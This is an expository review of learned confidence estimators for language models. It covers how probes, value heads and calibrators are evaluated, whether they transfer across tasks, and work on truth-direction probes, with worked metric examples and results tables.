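# Do learned confidence estimators for language models transfer to new tasks?

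## What a learned confidence estimator is and how its transfer is tested

A learned confidence estimator uses information about a language model's attempt at a question to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. It learns from answers that have already been graded. Developers want such scores because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and a reliable score would let a system withhold an answer or pass the question to a person. Graded examples are plentiful for trivia but scarce for most of what people ask, so an estimator's practical value depends on transfer, meaning whether it still works on questions unlike those it learned from.

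Suppose a developer asks a model ten thousand trivia questions, grades the answers, and trains a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. The classifier does well on new trivia questions. The developer then gives the model algebra problems and applies the same classifier, unchanged, even though its training data contained no equations.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on six open-weight models in *No Answer Needed*. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a classifier on the trivia dataset TriviaQA and measured how often it ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong. It did so 80% of the time on unseen trivia, 86% on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and 53% on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, where chance would give 50%. So the classifier transferred to simple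 sums but not to word problems. This result is hard to interpret without knowing what information the classifier had, how the answers were graded, and how well a method with no training would have done.

### Hidden states and the training set

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a vector for that token, called a hidden state, which is usually a few thousand numbers long. The hidden state contains whatever the model has computed so far that is relevant to its answer, along with a lot of information unrelated to whether the answer is correct, such as topic and phrasing.

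To build a training set, the developer asks the model questions, grades its answers, and stores each grade with the corresponding features. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model answered, and labeled it 1 or 0 according to whether the answer was correct. They avoided multiple choice, where a model can be right by luck, and picked datasets on which the models scored in the middle of the range, because a classifier needs many examples of both right and wrong answers. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) instead averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the answer. A score computed before the answer can reflect only the question and the model's reaction to it, while one computed afterwards can also reflect flaws in the answer.

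One question can also supply more than one grade. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training set 20 times as a success and 10 times as a failure, so the classifier learned to predict the share of answers that would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

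The grade is the correctness label, and it is less reliable than it looks. The simplest method compares strings, which works for one-word answers but marks correct paraphrases wrong. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference answer and needs a cut-off. AlignScore is a graded score from a smaller model that estimates whether the answer agrees with the reference. A judge is a second language model that compares the answer with the reference and labels it correct or incorrect. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compared these methods with human annotators. Judges agreed more closely with the annotators, while results from word-overlap and embedding scores varied with the cut-off. Only AlignScore and the judge were unaffected by answer length. If labels depend on length, an estimator can learn to use length as a signal of correctness, and it will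 appear accurate as long as the test labels have the same flaw.

Even exact grading can produce misleading labels. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found that 60.6% of a small reasoning model's answers to GSM8K problems were graded correct when the model could generate at most 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be parsed were correct. Many of the original errors were solutions cut off by the token limit, so a classifier trained on those labels would in part be predicting which solutions are long.

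### Four kinds of estimator

A probe is a small classifier trained on stored features while the language model stays fixed. *No Answer Needed* uses a very simple probe. It averages the hidden states separately for questions answered correctly and incorrectly, then draws a line through the two averages. A new question's score is its position along that line. Other probes use logistic regression or a small neural network.

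An added output head is an extra output attached to the model itself. Kadavath and colleagues added one that outputs P(IK) at the last token of the question and trained the entire model with it. Unlike fitting a probe, this training can change the model's hidden states to suit the prediction.

A fine-tuned model expresses its confidence through the probabilities it assigns to its ordinary vocabulary. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) showed the model a question and its proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to "ii". They trained the model on graded examples using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

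An auxiliary calibrator is a separate model that predicts whether the main model is correct, without access to the main model's internals. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) trained a small text classifier that takes only the question and the answer as input. They grouped similar questions into clusters, measured the main model's accuracy in each cluster, and trained the classifier to predict that accuracy. As a baseline, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a predictor with even less information, which they call an assessor. Its only input is a numerical summary of the question, produced by an unrelated embedding model.

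Successful transfer supports a different conclusion for each design. If a probe on a frozen model transfers, the useful information was already in the hidden states. If a fine-tuned model transfers, it may have acquired the ability to estimate confidence during training. If an auxiliary calibrator transfers, it must be using something visible in the text.

### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it.

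Calibration is whether the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies: of the answers that get 0.8, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

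Papers define the bins used to compute ECE differently. Ulmer and colleagues make them equally wide, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each. An estimator can also have a low ECE without ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. For example, if the model is right on 70% of a dataset, an estimator that outputs 0.7 for every answer has an ECE of zero.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. It penalises both poor ranking and poor calibration. Lower is better, and always guessing 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

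The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) starts from how people use the scores. Sort the answers by confidence, discard the least confident one after another, and plot the average quality of what remains. Let $A$ be the area under that curve. Random discarding gives a flat curve, and an oracle that always discards the worst remaining answer gives the highest possible one. Then

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{estimator}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

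A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, and 0 matches random discarding. Negative values mean the uncertainty is higher for accurate answers than for mistakes, which *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls "perverse". PRR accepts graded labels as well as right-or-wrong ones, so it suits summaries and other long answers. Some papers stop the curve early. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies language-model agents that defer when uncertain, stops at 50% rejection so that discarding most of the answers does not inflate the result.

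A small example shows how much these measures can differ under a shift. An estimator gives a score of 0.9 to half of a model's answers and 0.5 to the other half. On the source task, where the estimator was trained, the scores exactly match the model's accuracy on each half. On the target task, the model is less accurate on both halves, but the scores stay the same.

| | Source task | Target task |
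|---|---|---|
| Correct among answers scored 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| Correct among answers scored 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| PRR, whole curve | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| PRR, up to 50% rejection | 0.39 | 0.67 |

In a hypothetical example, an estimator scores 100 answers on the source task. Of the 70 right answers, 45 score 0.9 and 25 score 0.5. Of the 30 wrong answers, 5 score 0.9 and 25 score 0.5. That makes 2,100 pairs of a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in 1,125 pairs and ties in 850, so AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or 0.738. On the target task, 25 of the 30 right answers and 25 of the 70 wrong answers score 0.9, and the rest score 0.5. The numbers of wins and ties are the same, so AUROC is unchanged. But each group's accuracy is now 40 points below its score, and the Brier score is worse than that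 of always guessing 0.5. If a product showed only answers scored above 0.8, 90% of them would be right on the source task and 50% on the target task.

Subtracting 0.4 from every score would completely fix the calibration, but the developer needs graded answers from the target task to find that number. Temperature scaling, a common correction that stretches or squeezes scores around the midpoint, would not help because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. Losing the ranking is worse, because no rescaling that preserves the order can restore it. Kadavath and colleagues observed good ranking with poor probabilities in practice. On arithmetic, their trivia-trained head had an AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.042 for a head whose training included arithmetic.

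In the last two rows of the table, PRR changes considerably while AUROC stays the same, and whether PRR rises or falls depends on where the curve is cut off. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) nevertheless prefers PRR, on the ground that normalisation makes it resilient to an imbalance between right and wrong answers. PRR values from papers with different cut-offs are not comparable, and even within one paper the safest comparison is between methods on the same test set.

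### The token-probability baseline

A language model assigns a probability to each token it generates. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, which can serve as a confidence score without any extra training. Perplexity is a variant that corrects for length.

The weakness of sequence probability is that it measures confidence in a particular wording rather than in the answer. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice test in which two options are synonyms. A sensible model splits its probability between them, so each looks less certain than the underlying answer is. Free text allows many such synonyms, and extra words lower the product of token probabilities further. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Kapoor and colleagues found that token probabilities ranked answers well in the multiple-choice form, but perplexity was generally a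 poor guide when the model had to write the answer out. Sequence probability can still work on short free-text answers. Stacey and colleagues measured a PRR of 0.57 for it on short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but about zero on long ones.

Any claim of transfer needs a comparison with an untrained baseline such as token probability, whose score on the target task shows what a developer can get without training an estimator. If a trivia-trained probe scores 0.70 on algebra and token probability scores 0.75, the probe has beaten chance but training it has brought no improvement over the baseline. The model also computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, so a probe trained on those states may only have learned to approximate the probabilities.

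Other methods that need no training can also make a good transfer score less impressive. With Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia-trained probe in *No Answer Needed* scored 0.835 on simple sums, but asking the same model to state its confidence as a percentage scored 0.913. A fair test also needs a ceiling, which is the score of the same estimator trained on the target task. Without one, a low score might mean that transfer failed or that nothing predicts errors on that dataset.

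### Degrees of shift

The least demanding test uses new questions from the dataset that supplied the training examples. It provides a baseline for later scores rather than a test of transfer, and it is easy to get wrong. In earlier work, Kirin built several training rows from each question and split the rows at random, so rows from the same question ended up in both the training and test data, which inflated the results. Splitting by question prevents this.

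In same-task transfer, the estimator is tested on a new dataset with the same kind of task. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training on TriviaQA and testing on the science questions of SciQ. The topics change, but the model still recalls a fact and states it in a few words.

A transfer test can change the answer format while keeping the subject matter the same. Kapoor and colleagues did this by removing the options from MMLU, so that the model had to write an answer instead of choosing a letter. Moving from short answers to paragraphs is a larger format change, and it usually changes the labelling method as well.

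In cross-task transfer, the kind of work the model has to do changes, for example from trivia to algebra or summarisation. Papers define the term differently. Srey and colleagues group their datasets into short answers, yes-or-no verification and multiple choice, and count any move between groups as cross-task, though some of those moves are mainly changes of format. Stacey and colleagues, whose evaluation ProbeDrift covers several degrees of shift, use the term for moves between question answering and summarisation.

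The number of training datasets matters as well. Leave-one-out training pools several datasets and tests on one that was held out. This is often an easier test than it sounds, because the pool may contain a dataset similar to the held-out one. Each of these steps also changes several things at once. Stacey and colleagues concede that a new task usually brings a new domain, a different answer length and a different level of difficulty, so a drop in performance between trivia and algebra does not by itself show which of these changes caused it.

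### What a successful transfer leaves open

Suppose an estimator trained on trivia ranks algebra answers well and beats the baselines. The interesting explanation is that the model has a general signal, an internal feature that tracks correctness in the same way across tasks. At least two less interesting explanations would also account for the result.

Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote that their classifier could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" rather than whether this particular model can answer it. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests for this by trying to predict one model's correctness from a different model's hidden states for the same question. If the other model's states work as well, the estimator did not need information private to the first model. Kirin instead compares a right and a wrong answer that the model gave to the same question. On a synthetic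 logic task, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about each question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. Yet when comparing two answers to the same question, the probe still scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, though on only 73 pairs. Question difficulty cannot explain that result, but the text of the reasoning may explain much of it, since a fine-tuned language model reading the same tokens did about as well.

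The other is a surface cue that the datasets happen to share. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes a model that is weak on history. An estimator for that model can score well by recognising history questions, but it will assign low confidence to a question about Abraham Lincoln that the model can answer. Length is another surface cue. In Kirin's experiments on GSM8K, length features alone gave an AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.745 for the hidden states, though with the flawed labels described above.

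Testing an estimator on a more distant task helps rule out the possibility that it relies on surface cues such as topic or format. Two trivia datasets share so many of these cues that transfer between them rules out very little, but few of the cues carry over from trivia to algebra. Distance helps much less in ruling out reliance on question difficulty, because a hard question can look hard in any subject. Ruling that out requires comparing answers to the same question or comparing across models, however distant the new task is.

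## First transfer tests, 2020 to 2022

Researchers first tested this kind of transfer on reading comprehension, where a model finds the answer to a question inside a passage. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) asked when such a model should decline to answer. They trained BERT-base, an early language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They also used a small sample of a second dataset during development, then tested on questions drawn half from SQuAD and half from a third dataset held out of development. They chose the second and third datasets from a pool of five, and the results below are averages over all 20 ordered pairings.

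The estimator was an auxiliary calibrator, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer, and the five highest probabilities BERT gave to candidate answers. The untrained baseline, MaxProb, used only the highest probability. Another untrained method averaged the probability of the chosen answer over 30 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off (dropout). The table shows coverage, the share of questions the system could answer while maintaining a given accuracy.

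| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, after adding the third dataset to BERT's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Dropout average, no calibrator | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Calibrator with dropout features, trained on both | 60.0% | 35.0% |
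| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The calibrator beat MaxProb in every pairing. Its average gain at 80% accuracy was 7.9 points, but outside data contributed only 2.4 of them. The dropout average needs no training and did slightly better than the basic calibrator, but it takes 30 times as much computation.

MaxProb did badly because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. At a probability of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar data. A single cut-off therefore let through too many wrong answers from the unfamiliar half. When all the test questions came from one half of the mixture, the calibrator's advantage almost disappeared. This suggests that it had mostly learned to lower its confidence on questions from unfamiliar sources, and had learned much less about telling right answers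 from wrong ones within a source. Passage length, which differs greatly between datasets, probably helped it recognize unfamiliar sources, since coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7% without that feature.

Samples from similar datasets improved results most. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use snippets of web pages as passages, and a sample of either improved results on the other. No dataset improved results much on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Some apparent errors were labelling errors. With NewsQA as the third dataset and TriviaQA as the unseen one, Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 answers that the calibrator had scored highly and the grader had marked wrong. In 62, BERT had given a valid alternative or a slightly different span of the right text.

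Later work still compared new methods against MaxProb. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) calls it "a simple yet strong baseline", even though its error measure for a SQuAD-trained model rose from 6.7 on SQuAD to an average of 46.7 on other question-answering datasets. Part of that rise comes from the model making more mistakes, which no confidence score can prevent.

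### From output probabilities to hidden states

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, trained a calibrator that used a model's hidden states, which Kamath's had not. They asked BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, to answer TriviaQA questions from memory. It got 4.8% right, and only 13.7% of the answers it phrased confidently were correct. They then trained a small neural network on 50,000 graded answers to predict from the chatbot's hidden states whether an answer was correct.

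Its ECE of 0.018 is weak evidence of skill, because a constant guess of 4.8% would have an ECE of about zero. Average negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, is a better guide. The calibrator scored 0.165 on it, against about 0.193 for the constant guess, so its predictions helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Mielke's team used these predictions to decide how confidently the chatbot should phrase each answer. The share of confident answers that were right rose to 38.9%, but the chatbot now sounded confident on only 72 of 3,793 questions, down from 1,062.

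Mielke and colleagues also trained a BERT model using only the text. It scored 0.1635, marginally better than the calibrator that used hidden states. They suggested that BERT can recognise the kinds of question that are hard for the chatbot, such as those beginning with "who" or "which". They didn't test either version on a second dataset, so the comparison shows that hidden states were unnecessary on TriviaQA but not which version would transfer better.

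### Confidence in words, across kinds of arithmetic

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used test questions that differed more from the training questions but were still arithmetic. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage after its answer. The training questions covered addition, subtraction and a few related tasks such as rounding. The target percentage was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so an easy sum could get a low target if most sums of its type were hard.

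Lin's team then tested the model on two other sets. Multiply-divide had questions such as "What is 8 * 64?", and Multi-answer had questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on Multi-answer, so to be well calibrated on Multi-answer, the model had to give higher percentages than most of those in its training data. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 to label its answers true or false and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. The table gives Brier scores.

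| Source of the confidence score | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage in words, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Token probability, untrained | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Constant guess chosen on the training set | 0.341 | 0.153 |

On Multi-answer the written percentages were easily the best, but token probability is at a disadvantage there because the model spreads its probability over dozens of correct primes, so each one looks unlikely. On Multiply-divide, where each question has one right answer, the untrained token probability was the best of the four, and the written percentages did no better than a constant. Results were similar in the reverse direction. After training on Multiply-divide, the percentages scored 0.170 on addition and subtraction, against 0.155 for token probability. On Multi-answer they scored 0.363,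 much worse than before, probably because the new training set contained hardly any targets above 50%.

Lin and colleagues looked for simpler explanations of the transfer. A classifier that used only the number of digits, the operator and the number format scored 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on Multiply-divide. A version of GPT-3 that expressed confidence in one of five words instead of percentages scored 0.290 and 0.127. Visible signs of difficulty therefore accounted for nearly all of its performance on Multi-answer but not on Multiply-divide. GPT-3 was also almost as well calibrated with 50 examples in its prompt as after fine-tuning, which they took as tentative evidence that it already had relevant internal features. They acknowledged that the content and format of the questions "did not shift much".

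### From trivia to code and mathematics

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested much larger shifts. They first tried a method close to Lin's, asking the model to write how confident it was that it could answer. They hoped a few examples in the prompt would greatly improve these estimates on new tasks. Early experiments showed no major gain, so they switched to the added output head described earlier, which they call a value head.

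Each question supplied 30 graded answers as separate training rows. For a question with $k$ right answers, a prediction $p$ has the average loss

$$-\frac{k}{30}\log p-\left(1-\frac{k}{30}\right)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=k/30$. Thirty hard labels thus stand in for one soft label, the model's success rate on that question. The individual labels are noisy, and the team needed an unusually large batch of 7,680 rows for training to work well. Training updated every weight in the model, up to 52 billion of them.

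A model's success rate does not always reflect knowledge. Owain Evans pointed out to the team that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking at random.

For the main transfer test, they trained the estimator on TriviaQA alone and applied it to four other tasks. LAMBADA asks for the missing last word of a passage. The arithmetic set runs from single-digit sums to problems such as "What is 622 * 363 - 596?". In the Python task, the model has to complete a function from GitHub so that it passes the project's own tests. The last task was GSM8K. They then repeated the training with TriviaQA, LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python together. The results for the 52-billion-parameter model were as follows.

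| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

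The four-task version was trained on LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python, so its scores on those tasks are an upper limit for transfer to them. GSM8K is the only task that neither version was trained on.

Arithmetic is the clearest success, though only in ranking, since the probabilities were badly calibrated. The trivia-trained head even ranked arithmetic questions better than it ranked trivia. This may be due more to the arithmetic problems than to the model's self-knowledge. Some problems have one digit and others have five, so a person could guess which ones a language model will get wrong by counting digits. Kadavath's team did not compare the head with a simple rule like this.

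On LAMBADA, the head gave low scores to nearly every passage, including the many that the model could complete. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. Raising all the scores would have improved the calibration, but the ranking was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.606. The GSM8K Brier score looks better than it should, because the model failed most of those questions and low scores were usually right. Kadavath and colleagues describe the figure as somewhat misleading.

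The table also has no untrained baseline for the new tasks, so readers cannot tell whether the head trained on trivia does better there than methods that need no training. An appendix tests three such methods: the model's average loss on its own answer, the entropy of 200 sampled answers, and the average loss on 30 sampled answers placed one after another in a single context. The last two are high when the answers vary a lot. All three partly separated questions the model could answer from those it could not. The two measures of variety became less useful for larger models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, probably because those models found many different correct programs.

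Training on four tasks raised the GSM8K AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752, an early sign that pooled datasets can help on a task outside the pool. The pool included arithmetic, however, so the head may have improved because some of its training data was closer to GSM8K. Calibration also improved, but the four-task head was overconfident on GSM8K, whereas the trivia-trained head had mostly been underconfident. Raising scores to correct the trivia-trained head's underconfidence would therefore have made the four-task head's calibration worse.

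The trivia-trained heads transferred better on larger models. Across four sizes from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, their AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python generally rose with model size. Calibration also tended to improve, except on LAMBADA. The team ran GSM8K only on the largest model because it was too hard for the others.

Other researchers could not rerun the P(IK) experiments directly because, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note, the work used proprietary models and came without code. Their own probe on open models left the weights unchanged and still showed a similar contrast between easy sums and GSM8K, so fine-tuning cannot explain why the easy sums were predictable.

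### Source documents and hints

Kadavath and colleagues also tested how P(IK) changed when they added relevant information to a question. When they asked the 52-billion-parameter model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The head had been trained only on questions without accompanying documents. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

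This is harder to explain by question difficulty alone, because the question doesn't change. It could still reflect a surface cue, since a passage that shares words with the question looks helpful even if it doesn't contain the answer. The trivia experiment can't rule this out, because it compared relevant articles only with no article.

A further experiment added hints, some of them misleading, to GSM8K problems. The hints were worked solutions cut off at different points. P(IK) generally rose as more of a correct solution appeared. Bad hints, taken from the model's own solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, led to lower scores than good hints, though the scores were still somewhat too high. Solutions to unrelated problems lowered the score, so the head was responding to more than the presence of mathematical text. It was less good at distinguishing correct solutions from plausible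 wrong ones, which is harder and more useful. The four-task head responded more consistently than the trivia-trained one, especially to partial hints.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A head that had learned only how hard questions are in general could produce much of this evidence. To test for that, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset. The other was trained on a single pass through the same data mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The two were about equally capable but did not know all the same things.

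Each model was trained separately on TriviaQA to predict P(IK). The comparison then used only test questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly, 650 by A and 826 by B.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Mean P(IK) from A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Mean P(IK) from B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given higher scores to the easier group of questions. The differences were small, at 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B, and the two sets of scores overlapped heavily.

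Even a clear difference here would not show where the information came from. Each head had learned from its own model's grades, and those grades reveal which topics the model is good at. A separate text classifier trained on A's grades could learn the same thing, much as Mielke's BERT did for the chatbot.

The team next trained both A and B to predict A's correctness, then trained both to predict B's. If a model has useful access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own results better than the other model does. B did predict its own correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846 for A. There was almost no difference in predicting A's correctness, with 0.8633 for A and 0.8631 for B. B may have been a slightly better starting point in general, and each model may also have had a small advantage on its own results. The two effects would cancel for A's correctness and add up for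 B's. But with only two models and no error bars, the differences could also be noise. Kadavath's team called the findings "mixed but encouraging".

Later versions of the test were less encouraging. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar crossed experiment on MMLU with two much larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. When the estimators were given the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better. Without the answers, the two predicted each model's correctness about equally well. In *Masked by Consensus*, probes on a model's own hidden states likewise had little or no advantage over probes on another model's when tested on every question in a dataset. Full test sets include questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and general difficulty is enough to predict the outcome on those questions. The 2022 comparison of mean scores left them out, so it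 tests self-knowledge more directly, though the effect it found was small.

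## Probes for true and false statements, from 2023

In 2023 researchers began training probes to classify sentences they had written, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", as true or false. Kadavath's team had earlier predicted whether a model would answer correctly, so their labels came from grading the model's own answers. The true/false labels depend only on the facts, so they are the same for every model and require no grading.

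A developer could use such a probe as a confidence estimator by applying it to the model's answers, but it may miss the model's own mistakes. The falsehoods in these datasets are mostly ones that the model has the knowledge to reject. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose statements that their models were very likely to understand, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". When a model makes a mistake of its own, it may never have learned the fact, and then its hidden states may contain nothing that contradicts the wrong answer. Marks and Tegmark also exclude question answering from their definition of truth, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value in their sense.

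The two questions overlap. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes how a model can write a falsehood that it could later recognise as false. A model can't revise a token once it has written it, so after "Pluto is the smallest" it has few true ways to finish the sentence. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Random sampling can also pick a bad token. A truth probe could catch errors like these, but probably not errors that come from ignorance.

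### SAPLMA and its held-out topics

Azaria and Mitchell named their probe SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). They built a dataset of 6,084 statements on six topics. For five topics, they wrote true sentences from a table of facts and made false versions by substituting a value from another row. For example, hydrogen has atomic number 1 in the true version and 34 in the false one. For the sixth topic, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote the facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

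Every topic here has roughly as many true statements as false ones, so recognising that a statement is about chemistry doesn't help predict whether it is true. This kind of cue had worked well on TriviaQA, where Mielke's BERT model predicted a chatbot's mistakes from the kind of question.

SAPLMA is a small neural network with three hidden layers. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on hidden states from five of the topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning what true statements about one topic look like. The table gives its accuracy with OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model. The BERT column gives the accuracy of the same classifier trained on BERT's representation of each sentence. The last column gives the accuracy of a method that needs no training and compares the probability OPT assigns to a statement after "It is true that" with the probability after "It is false that".

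| Held-out topic | SAPLMA, layer 20 | BERT | "It is true that" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 54% | 52% |
| Inventions | 73% | 55% | 51% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 56% | 57% |
| Animals | 61% | 52% | 49% |
| Companies | 81% | 55% | 69% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 53% | 58% |
| Average | 71% | 54% | 56% |

The average is slightly inflated because it comes from layer 20, the best of the five layers Azaria and Mitchell tried. The probe still clearly beat both baselines on average, and with Llama 2 7B the average rose to 83%. They took this as evidence that the model internally represents whether a statement is true. Later researchers retrained the same design on graded answers, which makes it a full confidence estimator.

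### Negated statements

Nearly all the sentences in the six topics are affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA 30b and tested it on negated sentences. For example, they changed "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which changed the label from true to false.

On ordinary scientific facts, a topic held out of training, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On the negated facts, they were right only 37% to 41% of the time. Scores this far below 50% mean the probes were still picking up something related to truth, but with the sign reversed.

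Levinstein and Herrmann then made the test much easier by adding the affirmative versions of the same facts to the training set, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in others.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a feature might be how closely a model associates two terms. For example, a model may represent Beijing and China as closely associated because they often appear together in text. The table shows how this association relates to truth.

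| Statement | True? | Closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing is in France | No | No |
| Beijing is not in China | No | Yes |
| Beijing is not in France | Yes | No |

If the training set has only affirmative statements, a probe for association and a probe for truth give identical answers. The association probe is wrong on every negated statement. Testing on affirmative statements about a new topic can't distinguish the two probes, because companies are associated with their headquarters just as cities are with their countries.

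The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability a model assigns to it can also reverse when the statement is negated. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about cities, but −0.63 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still rates "France" as the most likely country.

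### The case for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark tested whether models have a linear truth direction, a single direction in the space of hidden states that separates true statements from false ones, whatever their topic. They used the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2 and datasets of statements with fixed templates, covering the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

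Their preferred probe uses the direction from the model's average activation on false statements to its average activation on true ones. *No Answer Needed* later applied the same method to answer correctness.

Probes transferred well in the two larger models. Those trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. The two datasets share almost no words or subject matter, so a shared topic is unlikely to explain this result. Probes also transferred better when the training set included opposites, such as city statements with and without "not", or both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. This would be expected if opposites cancel out features such as association, which correlate with truth in half of the data and with falsehood in the other half.

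Marks and Tegmark also checked that their truth probes weren't just detecting likely text. They trained separate likelihood probes on passages with no factual content, which ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The likelihood probes were good at telling true from false Spanish translations, where the likely statements are nearly always the true ones, but did worse than chance on some datasets where likely statements tend to be false. So the truth probes were using something more than likelihood.

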